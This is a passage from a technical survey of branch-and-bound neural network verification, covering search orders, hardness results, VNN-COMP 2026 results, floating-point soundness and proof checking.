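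The assumption that a half's bound is never lower than its parent's usually holds in practice, but not always, because optimised slopes can give a looser relaxation after a split than before it. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in alpha-beta-CROWN on 500 problems with five image classifiers. The bound stayed the same or rose in 96.6% to 99.9% of the steps from a subproblem to one of its halves, depending on the network. Giving each half the higher of its own bound and its parent's, as ReachLipBnB does, restores the assumption.

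### When a good incumbent comes late

Order hardly matters in the example because the incumbent is already optimal at level 1, where x = 3 happens to be a midpoint. If we test the left end of each box instead, the search finds the minimum later, and the orders differ more:

| Order | Boxes bounded, testing midpoints | Boxes bounded, testing left ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-first | 35 | 35 |
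| Breadth-first | 35 | 37 |
| Depth-first, right half first | 35 | 35 |
| Depth-first, left half first | 35 | 45 |

All four searches use U − ε as the threshold for setting boxes aside. The last one processes ten boxes in [0, 2], narrowing down the local minimum at x = 1, before it searches [2, 4] and finds a lower output.

The order of search can greatly affect how many boxes must be bounded. Suppose that the global minimum is −1, but every test gives 0 until the search reaches one particular box at level 20. Boxes containing the minimum have a lower bound of −1. All others have a lower bound of −0.5 down to level 19 and 0 at level 20. Best-first search reaches the minimum in 20 splits and finishes after bounding 41 boxes. Breadth-first search bounds about two million. Depth-first search might also bound only 41, but if it starts in the wrong half of the input box, it bounds about a million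 boxes there first. If an attack found the minimum at the start, no splitting would be needed.

When only the sign of the minimum matters, U is 0 from the start. If the property holds, every order splits the same boxes, those with lower bounds below 0. The proof that the example network's output is at least −1 takes 11 boxes in any order. If the property fails, the search stops at the first counterexample, so a good order can save a lot of work.

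### Batches on a graphics processor

Alpha-beta-CROWN bounds boxes in batches because bounding a single box leaves most of a graphics processor idle, and bounding thousands may take hardly any longer. The algorithm in Li and colleagues' tutorial stores the boxes in a stack. Each round removes up to B boxes from the top, splits those that need it, and puts the halves on top.

The batch size B determines the order. With B = 1 the search is depth-first, because the newest boxes are on top. If B is at least the number of open boxes, each round takes all of them, and the search is breadth-first. The 11-box proof takes 11 rounds with B = 1 but five with B = 4, one for each level.

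Early in a search, a large batch can hold every open box, so the order of search is fixed. Each level has at most twice as many boxes as the one before, so level 13 has at most 8,192. With a batch size of B = 10,000, the first 14 rounds are breadth-first whatever rule the program uses to pick boxes. When a specification has several conditions that must all hold, the program puts the boxes for all of them on the same stack, which helps fill the batches.

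ReachLipBnB combines batches with best-first search. In each round, it sorts the boxes by lower bound and splits the 512 with the lowest bounds. In the test with two state variables described earlier, 20 minimisation problems took about 8,800 splits in total at the strictest tolerance, or about 440 each. An average search therefore never had more than 512 boxes open, so it split all of them in every round. Sorting made no difference, and the search was in effect breadth-first.

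Large batches waste some work when the incumbent is poor, because they include boxes that a better incumbent would soon have pruned. But those boxes add little time if the processor would otherwise have been idle. This waste does not occur in a sign-only proof.

### Searching for counterexamples first

Two related programs choose the order by estimating which subproblem is most likely to contain a counterexample. The first is ABONN, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, compare with breadth-first search. The second is Oliva, from Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Both split neurons, and both score an open subproblem by

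λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · ℓ/ℓ_min,

where K is the number of neurons in the network, ℓ is the subproblem's lower bound and ℓ_min is the lowest bound. A bound far below 0 suggests a violation. So does a bound that is still negative after many splits, because fewer relaxed neurons remain that could have made it too low.

Both programs set λ to 0.5, but the depth term has little influence. After 20 splits in a network with 6,244 neurons, it adds 0.0016, while the other term can add up to 0.5. Oliva's greedy version always picks the highest score, so it is close to best-first search.

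The other versions sometimes choose a subproblem with a lower score, in case the scores are misleading. ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that balances promising branches against neglected ones. It starts at the original problem and moves down through the earlier splits. At each one it picks the side with the higher value of

best score on that side + 0.2 √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of subproblems created so far on that side and N is the number in the whole branch. If one side has 80 subproblems and the other 20, the bonuses are about 0.07 and 0.14. ABONN then picks the smaller side unless its best score is at least 0.07 lower.

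Oliva's second version is partly based on simulated annealing, which makes many random choices early and fewer later. If the two sides' scores differ by 0.1, it picks a side at random about 90% of the time at first, but 13% after 300 rounds. Otherwise it takes the side with the higher score.

Fukuda and colleagues used 552 robustness problems and Zhang and colleagues used 690, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The table shows how many each program solved. The two breadth-first columns differ because the two groups used different sets of problems.

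| Network | Breadth-first | ABONN | Breadth-first | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 95 | 92 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 59 | 57 | 65 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 27 | 106 | 42 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 23 | 67 | 33 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 26 | 75 | 40 | 131 | 112 |

Oliva's large gains on the CIFAR-10 networks come mainly from finding counterexamples sooner. Zhang and colleagues report that it was typically 2.5 to 3 times faster than breadth-first search on violated properties in two of these networks, but about as fast on properties that hold. This is expected, because a proof requires the same splits in any order.

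Fukuda and colleagues also saw faster proofs on the deep CIFAR-10 network, and suggest that their order led to better choices of neurons. But in their published algorithm, the choice of neuron depends only on the splits that define the subproblem, so the order shouldn't affect it, and the cause of the faster proofs is unclear.

It is also unclear how much the new scores improve on best-first search. Both papers treat breadth-first search as the standard method, although Bunel and colleagues had used best-first search years earlier. Zhang and colleagues give a partial answer in one of their tests of Oliva, where they varied λ from 0, which is best-first search, to 1, which is depth-first search and always takes the deepest subproblem. On 25 problems, the average speed-up over breadth-first search was between 3.39 and 4.69 for every value of λ, with the highest at 0.5, so best-first and depth-first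 search each achieved most of the gain on their own.

A poor guess can also delay finding a counterexample. On one MNIST problem, the greedy version took about 50 times as long as breadth-first search, although Zhang and colleagues expect no significant slowdown from changing the order.

The advantage may be smaller in a complete verification program. The published algorithms test only the input obtained from the relaxation, and don't run PGD first. In the 2026 competition, PGD alone found most of the known counterexamples, and the order of search can only help with the rest. Both papers report solving more problems than alpha-beta-CROWN on the CIFAR-10 networks, but the only hardware they list is an eight-core processor, and alpha-beta-CROWN is designed for graphics processors.

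### Skipping boxes along a branch

Every order must split certain boxes, but the search doesn't have to bound each one before splitting it. Ren and colleagues' program, BMiner, fixes several neurons at once and bounds only the result. If the bound is negative, the program goes deeper. If it is positive, the program goes back to the first point on the branch where the proof succeeds, then adds the opposite side of every split leading to that point to its list so that all cases are covered.

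Suppose the bound first becomes positive after 20 splits. An ordinary search computes 21 bounds along that branch. BMiner's simpler version computes 11, first at depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and then at 24, 20, 18 and 19 to narrow the range. If the bound first becomes positive after three splits, however, BMiner's simpler version computes five bounds and the ordinary search computes four.

A second version predicts the depth by extending a straight line through the bounds it has already computed. If the original problem has a bound of −2 and the bound after four splits is −1.2, the line reaches 0 at depth 10, so the program tries that depth next. On branches of 16 to 40 splits in two test problems, this version needed about six bounds per branch, compared with about 11 for the simpler version.

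If the splits stay the same, skipping can avoid at most just under half of the bounds, because a search that ends with n proved subproblems has split n − 1 others and must still bound the n at the ends of the branches. The measured savings over alpha-beta-CROWN are consistent with this limit. The second version reduced the average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network, and by 44.7% in the best case. In the worst case it was 16.7% slower, because it went too deep and had to backtrack. The simpler version saved about 4% on average.

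Most branches are short, and skipping saves little time on them. When Ren and colleagues compared the second version with depth-first search on two CIFAR-10 networks, the median branch took about the same time with both. They ran these tests on CPUs and left GPUs to future work, so it isn't known how much time skipping would save in a search that already bounds thousands of boxes at once.

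## How the work grows and what current tools can settle

Better bounds, splits and search orders can greatly reduce the number of boxes, but no known version of branch-and-bound keeps the number small on every network, and there is good reason to think none can. Current programs still settle most of the problems researchers give them. They succeed on some networks with over a hundred million weights but fail on some with fewer than a hundred thousand.

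### Turning a logical formula into a network

Bunel and colleagues credit the hardness proof to Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017. To see why the problem is hard, one can build a network whose minimum shows whether a logical formula can be true.

Take a formula made of clauses such as "a or not b or c", each with three different variables, and ask whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The neuron

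ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) = ReLU(b − a − c)

outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for the other seven.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and if they all equal 1/2, every clause neuron outputs 0 whatever the formula is. To prevent this, we add two neurons for each variable:

ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 1/2).

This term is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1, and rises to 1/2 halfway between them. Let f be the sum of all the clause neurons and all these extra terms. If the formula can be true, the minimum of f over the box is 0. Otherwise, the minimum is at least 1:

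1. Take any input and round each coordinate to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. The extra terms add up to the total distance moved, D.
2. The rounded input makes some clause false, so that clause's neuron outputs 1 there.
3. Moving back to the original input changes the neuron's output by at most D, so it is still at least 1 − D.
4. Therefore f is at least D + (1 − D) = 1.

The formula can be true exactly when the minimum of f − 1/2 is negative. A method that found the sign of the minimum in polynomial time for every ReLU network could therefore decide in polynomial time whether any such formula can be true, and likewise solve every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Approximating the minimum doesn't help, because the minimum of f is either 0 or at least 1, so an estimate with an error of 0.4 would still show whether the formula can be true.

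Under the triangle relaxation, the upper line for ReLU(a − 1/2) on [0, 1] is a/2, so the relaxed version of each extra term can be 0 for every a. The relaxation therefore reaches its minimum of 0 with every input at 1/2, whether or not the formula can be true. Branch-and-bound has to split, and with v variables it may need up to 2ᵛ subproblems, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built in a similar way from random formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four programs gave the right answer on all of them, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Many individual problems can therefore be solved quickly even though the general problem is hard in the worst case.

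### Networks with few inputs or few layers

This construction needs one input per variable, so it leaves open whether networks with few inputs are easy to minimise. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has at most about n^(hd) linear regions. If d and h are fixed, the time needed to list the regions and minimise over each therefore grows polynomially with n, but the exponent is large. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks (n = 50, d = 5 and h = 6), the upper bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹ regions.

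*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can avoid having d in the exponent of n. This rules out a time of, for instance, 2ᵈ times n³. The proof starts from a graph problem in which the vertices come in k groups, and the task is to pick one vertex from each group so that an edge joins every pair of chosen vertices. Known methods need time that grows like n to a power proportional to k. The proof turns this problem into a network with one hidden layer and a number of inputs proportional to k. A method that avoided d in the exponent of n would therefore solve the graph problem much faster than researchers think possible.

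They also show that listing the regions is essentially the best approach in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture that deciding whether a set of three-variable clauses can all be satisfied at once takes time exponential in the number of variables.

Even with a single input, the problem is NP-hard when the number of layers can grow. This fits the earlier one-input example, where each extra layer multiplies the number of linear pieces by four.

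These theorems concern whether the output is positive for some real input, with no box restricting the inputs. If we flip the output's sign, the question becomes whether the minimum is negative. Restricting the inputs to a large enough box doesn't change the answer, because if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive somewhere within a distance of the origin that we can calculate from the network's weights.

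### Why boxes crowd around the minimiser

In the run on the example network with interval arithmetic, three boxes survived at every level, all next to the minimum at x = 3. A box with no output better than the incumbent survives if the error in its lower bound is too large for the bound to rule it out. Near x = 3 the output rises by 2 for each unit of distance, while the error is proportional to the box's width w. Halving w also halves the distance within which boxes survive, so their number stays the same. In global optimisation, this persistence of boxes around a minimum is called the cluster problem.

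The cluster grows quickly with more inputs. Suppose we give each of d inputs its own copy of the example network and add the outputs. The global minimum is 0, where every input equals 3. The middle column below shows how many boxes remain after each round of halving every coordinate, if the incumbent is already at the minimum and the boxes are narrow enough. The last column shows how many boxes a complete search computes bounds for if it uses optimised slopes instead.

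| Inputs | Survivors per level, interval arithmetic | Whole search, optimised slopes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 25 | 7 |
| 3 | 231 | 13 |
| 5 | 22,363 | 39 |
| 10 | about 2.7 billion | 545 |

Optimised slopes prevent the crowding because they give the exact minimum of each copy after one split at x = 2. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because the search has to combine the two halves of each coordinate, but much more slowly.

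The number of boxes left to search also depends on the function's shape near its minimum. Around a smooth minimum, the output may rise only by r² at distance r. If the lower bound on a box of width w has an error of w, the search cannot discard boxes within about √w of the minimum. With one input, that leaves about 2/√w boxes, or 20 at a width of 0.01 and 200 at 0.0001, so the number grows as the search divides boxes further. An error proportional to w² keeps the number roughly constant, which is one reason to use linear bounds on smooth activations.

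Crowding also helps explain why properties with small margins take so long to prove, since they force the search deep into the cluster.

### Inputs, width and margin in tests

To measure such effects, Bunel and colleagues created a set of 27 problems called PCAMNIST, which includes the margin tests on odd and even digits described earlier. Instead of pixels, the networks receive the image's first k principal components, which are its coordinates along the directions in which the images vary most. The basic network has 10 inputs and four layers of 25 neurons, and the property holds with a margin of 1,000. Each of the other problems changes one of these values:

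- **Inputs:** from 5 to 784
- **Layers:** from 2 to 7
- **Neurons per layer:** from 10 to 100
- **Margin:** from −10,000 to 10,000, where a negative margin means that the property fails

Run times rose as the number of inputs and neurons per layer increased and as the margin shrank. The trends were similar for almost all the programs, so Bunel and colleagues conclude that some properties are hard in themselves, not just for a particular solver. No program solved more than half of the problems within two hours.

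Most settings have only one network, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Bunel and colleagues themselves warn in their 2020 paper against generalising from such a small set.

The accuracy figures suggest that a designer can sometimes avoid the extra work by using fewer neurons or inputs. With 10 inputs and four layers, a network with 10 neurons per layer classified 95.75% of the test digits correctly, the same as one with 100. Accuracy was 98.69% with 25 inputs and 98.64% with all 784, but it fell to 87.3% with only five.

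### The 2026 competition

The best recent evidence comes from VNN-COMP 2026, a competition among 13 programs. Its main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The people who proposed a benchmark also set its time limits, which normally could total no more than six hours. Each team chose one of three cloud computers of equal cost. Ten picked one with a 24 GB graphics processor, and three picked one with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor.

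On each benchmark, the program with the most points received a score of 100, and the others received a proportional share. A program could therefore score at most 2,400 in total. Speed earned no extra points as long as the answer came within the limit. These are the top four programs, with SuperSimple for comparison:

| Program | Score | Problems settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
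| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 94% of the problems. Nearly a third of the problems come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and without that benchmark it settled 91%. It also settled all 245 problems in a second track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the main track.

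These rates probably overstate how well the programs would do on a new problem. Participants voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, and developers could adjust their programs' settings in advance. NeuralSAT's developers say their program needs no such tuning.

The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, but this doesn't explain its win. Vibecheck scored slightly more on those seven, 646 points to 644. Alpha-beta-CROWN gained its lead on the other benchmarks, mainly on one with traffic signs.

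Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some properties took days to check, and the checks on others never finished. In 2026, three programs (alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45.

#### A verifier written by an AI agent

Vibecheck, the program in second place, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines many of the methods described above, including bound propagation, optimised slopes, mixed-integer solving and a branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor. Its developers call this search "maybe new".

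The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it, and it settled only 56 fewer problems than alpha-beta-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018. Bak is an experienced verification researcher and one of the competition's organisers, so the result doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same.

### What splitting adds

SuperSimple computes lower bounds with CROWN and optimised slopes but never splits. Comparing its proofs with alpha-beta-CROWN's gives a rough measure of what splitting contributes:

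| Benchmark | Problems | SuperSimple: proofs | alpha-beta-CROWN: proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| Networks used in computer systems | 194 | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 0 | 139 |

Over the whole main track, SuperSimple produced 27% as many proofs as alpha-beta-CROWN. By contrast, PGD alone found most of the counterexamples.

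The zeros on the two sets of images exaggerate the difference. The alpha-beta-CROWN team built these benchmarks and removed the images that CROWN could verify without splitting. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, and alpha-beta-CROWN adds cutting planes and, for smaller networks, a mixed-integer solver. ACAS Xu is a fairer test because nobody selected its properties for being hard to prove without splitting. SuperSimple proved 39% of the properties known to hold there. Splitting was hardly necessary on the malware classifiers.

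### Why parameter count is a poor guide

A network's parameters are its weights and biases. One might expect a network with more of them to be harder to verify, but the competition shows no such pattern. The last column gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
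| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

(ACT, another entry, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and no other program produced a counterexample.)

VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, yet alpha-beta-CROWN settled all of the VGG16 problems. Some of them allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the network's neurons stable. The drone controller is tiny, but only alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. Each property covers a ring-shaped region of the system's states, while image properties usually cover a small box around one photograph.

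The number of unstable neurons in the box is often a better guide than the total number of neurons. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark makes this point directly. It takes an existing network and rewrites it so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For instance, an active neuron passes on its input z unchanged, but a network can also compute z as

t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z),

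where t is a value inside the range of z. Both new neurons are unstable, and relaxing them separately loosens the bound even though the function is the same.

The difficulty depends on the size of the box as well as the size of the network, as Bunel and colleagues point out. They tested the same digit classifiers with different limits on how much each pixel could change.

A system may also include a large model that the program doesn't verify. For the sentence classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The competition networks receive 30 numbers per sentence and have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. A proof covers every list of numbers inside a box, but it doesn't cover the language model. A rephrased sentence has a guarantee only if its numbers fall inside the box.

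### Problems that remain unsettled

Some of the hardest problems in the competition came from image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six of them to classify small photographs correctly even when every pixel changes slightly. He ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, about 5%. The timeouts alone took nearly 35 days of computation.

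The rate varies across the four networks trained on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network provably classifies correctly throughout the box.

| Network | Largest pixel change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
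| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The standard network has the same architecture in both rows but had fewer timeouts with the larger boxes. This may be because Kaulen trained a separate network for each box size. Training for the larger boxes seems to have produced networks that are easier to verify but much less accurate.

For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 of these properties, ten per network, favouring difficult ones. Alpha-beta-CROWN had previously timed out on 18 of them and needed between 100 and 1,000 seconds for another 18. In the competition, with a time limit averaging six minutes, it settled 38 of the 60, while Vibecheck settled 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as alpha-beta-CROWN, but proved nothing, so the programs differed mainly in how many properties they proved.

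Networks that control physical systems pose a further difficulty, because a program has to bound the network and the system's motion together over many time steps. Akinwande and colleagues still consider scalability the central obstacle there.

Timeouts can also make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but more than twice as many timeouts. If all the unsettled properties held, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.61% and the standard network's would be 72.62%, so the wide network may be more robust.

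## How a certificate can be wrong and how it can be checked

When a search times out, the user at least knows that the question is still open. A false proof gives no such warning.

The first run on the example network ended with 20 boxes that cover [0, 4], each with a lower bound of at least −0.0625. This certificate claims that the formula for f gives at least −0.0625 for every real x from 0 to 4, if all the arithmetic is exact. It can mislead a user in four ways:

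- The verifier may round a number the wrong way while computing a bound.
- The computer that runs the network also rounds, so its outputs can differ from the formula's.
- The verifier may contain a programming error.
- Inputs that matter may lie outside the box.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a verifier computes the lower bound 1 − 0.0004 − 1. The exact answer is −0.0004, but the computer rounds 1 − 0.0004 = 0.9996 to 1.00 and gets a bound of 0. A sign-only search would then discard a box where the output may be negative.

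The usual defence is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Here 0.9996 becomes 0.999 and the bound becomes −0.001, which is slightly too low but valid. Outward rounding makes every range a little wider, so a property that holds by a tiny margin may become impossible to prove. Some programs offer this protection only on certain hardware. PyRAT, for instance, can run on ordinary or graphics processors, but its developers promise floating-point soundness only on ordinary ones.

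Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that neglecting rounding can make a verifier's answers false. They first found inputs to a trained network that disproved a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed a network for which an incomplete verifier, one that may answer "unknown", gave wrong results. The false claims in their first attack concerned synthetic images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported violations around unaltered test images, within the certified distance.

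In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that causes numerical errors in the optimisation solvers some verifiers rely on. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports results for this attack on eight verifier set-ups. The attack succeeded against three, all of which use optimisation in some form. The verifiers that rely on bound propagation alone were not vulnerable to it.

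### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a perfect proof about the formula may not hold for the program that runs the network. Double precision, a common floating-point format, can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that only the even ones. Consider a neuron that adds the four numbers 1, 1, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³, whose exact sum is 2:

| Order of addition | Running total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
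| 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ | 2, then 2⁵³ + 2, then 2 | 2 |
| 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³ | 2⁵³, then 2⁵³, then 0 | 0 |

In the second row, 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds back to 2⁵³, so both ones disappear. The order in which a real system adds numbers depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs it processes at once. On a parallel processor, the order can change from run to run.

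Outward rounding doesn't solve this problem. Every step in the first row is exact, so a verifier that adds in that order gets the interval [2, 2], which excludes the 0 in the second row. Szász and colleagues prove that an interval computed with outward rounding always contains the exact result, and that it also contains the deployed result if the verifier adds in the deployed order. If that order is unknown, the interval may exclude the deployed result. They suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest possible result is NP-hard, and sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably find it.

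To show what an attacker could do with this, they hid backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits. Each backdoor contains a neuron that adds constants much like those in the table. The neuron's result depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and switches the rest of the network between right and wrong answers. A network with one of these backdoors, run in the programming library PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly when it processed ten images at a time, and 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

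They then ran ten verifier set-ups, including three of β-CROWN, on 100 images. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on order. Six missed the second hardest, and none missed the easiest. The network with the hardest order-dependent backdoor behaves normally in exact arithmetic, so the verifiers were right about the formula but wrong about what a deployed program could do. However, this backdoor didn't activate in any of the eight environments tested.

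An attacker put enormous constants in these networks, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything similar. The attack matters most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted source. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very little, so rounding error matters mainly when a property holds by a small margin.

### Fixed orders and safety margins

One defence is to make the deployed computation predictable and have the verifier use the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues expect verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check that someone else ran a network correctly, notes that software libraries with reproducible results exist but are slower and take engineering effort. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and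 makes it possible to bound the rounding error.

The verifier can also leave a margin for rounding. A standard result in numerical analysis says that adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most about

(n − 1) u S,

where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is the largest relative error in one addition. In double precision u is 2⁻⁵³, and in single precision it is 2⁻²⁴. For the four numbers in the table, the limit is about 3 · 2⁻⁵³ · 2⁵⁴ = 6, which covers the actual error of 2. For a neuron that adds 784 terms in single precision with S = 50, it is about 0.002. The actual error is usually much smaller, but the verifier has to allow for the worst case and carry it through all the later layers.

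Allowing for rounding errors makes proofs longer. Suppose that the deployed output of the example network must be at least −0.1, and that rounding can change it by up to 0.09. The verifier then has to prove that the exact output is at least −0.01, which takes 53 boxes instead of 35. A fixed margin such as 0.0001 takes less work, but it protects the user only if someone has shown that the rounding errors are smaller than the margin.

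Research on this problem continues. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), for example, deals with certificates based on limits on a network's slope.

### Programming errors and missing inputs

Testing the computed bounds on sample inputs can catch some programming errors, but it can't prove that the bounds are right. ACT, one of the programs in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the outputs lie within its bounds. If a program reported a lower bound of 0.5 for the example network on [2, 4], testing x = 3 would expose the mistake, because the output there is 0.

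A program can also prove the wrong property. The competition's original file format for properties had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own software to read it. Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the programs accepted. A version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and ready-made software for reading it.

Checking the proof cannot show whether the box contains the right inputs. The MetaRoom benchmark, for example, tests whether image classifiers still recognise an object when the camera moves, but its properties cover only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. A valid proof of these properties doesn't cover the much larger movements that a robot's camera will make.

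### How the 2026 competition checked counterexamples

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof because anyone can run the network on it. But that run also involves rounding, so earlier competitions accepted inputs that missed the stated limits by less than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing this tolerance changes the problem being solved.

Suppose the property is that the example network's output is always above −0.00005. The property holds because the minimum is 0. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 3 would count as a counterexample, because its output of 0 is only 0.00005 above the limit. One program could prove the property while another submitted x = 3, and both answers could count as correct.

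In 2026, the organisers ran every submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. They ignored the outputs that the verifiers had reported. The input had to satisfy its limits exactly, and the result then depended on the output:

- If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample earned full points and refuted any program that had reported a proof.
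- If it missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, it still earned full points but could not refute a proof.

In the example, both programs would therefore still get points. The new rule does stop a near miss from overturning a correct proof, and inputs slightly outside the box no longer count. Ladner and colleagues call it a compromise, because the official run also rounds. An input very close to the limit could pass on one computer and fail on another.

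The organisers penalised false proofs and also reports of a violation without a valid counterexample. The counts for the main track combine these two very different failures:

| Program | Penalties | Where they occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers (54), three others (4) |
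| SuperSimple | 14 | networks built from logical formulas |
| ACT | 10 | shifted images of digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | networks built from logical formulas |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five programs, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

Agate's penalties seem to be mostly failed counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, says a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples made them invalid, and he says he has since fixed it. The results fit this explanation. Agate received credit for 254 proofs but no counterexamples, and it had 46 penalties on ACAS Xu, where 47 properties are violated.

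Alpha-beta-CROWN was penalized only once, on a problem that no program settled. Nobody had a valid counterexample for that problem, so a reported proof would have counted as correct. The program must therefore have submitted a counterexample that failed the check.

SuperSimple's 14 penalties are harder to explain. All are on formulas that can be true, meaning a counterexample exists. SuperSimple also received credit for 31 proofs on formulas that cannot be true, although it never splits. For the similar network built earlier, the relaxation has the same minimum whether or not the formula can be true, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Rounding could explain the results. If the relaxed minimum lies exactly at the limit, even a tiny error in the wrong direction produces a "proof" that is correct only by chance. This is only a guess, because the published tables don't show whether SuperSimple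 reported proofs or invalid counterexamples on those 14 problems. They don't show this for NeuralSAT or nnenum either.

### Checking a proof without trusting the search

The competition accepts a reported proof unless another program finds a counterexample. In a stricter approach, the verifier records its proof so that a separate program can check it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that this is useful because verifiers are usually too complex to prove correct, but a proof checker can be simple enough.

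For a search that splits inputs, the record consists of the tree of splits and the numbers needed to rebuild each bound. The boxes at the ends of the branches are the leaves of the tree. With optimised slopes, the search on the example network split [0, 4] once, at x = 2, so its record is short:

| Leaf | Recorded slope | Rebuilt lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [0, 2] | α₂ = 1/2 | 2 − x + (x − 1) = 1 |
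| [2, 4] | α₄ = 1/2 | 6 − 2x + 2(x − 3) = 0 |

The checker then works as follows:

1. It follows the splits from [0, 4] and confirms that the parts of each box cover it without a gap. The leaves then cover the whole input box.
2. In each leaf, it recomputes the neurons' limits, confirms that the recorded slopes are between 0 and 1, and rebuilds the bound.
3. It takes the smallest of these bounds, here 0, as the global lower bound.
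4. It evaluates the network at the incumbent, x = 3. The output is 0, so the global minimum is exactly 0.

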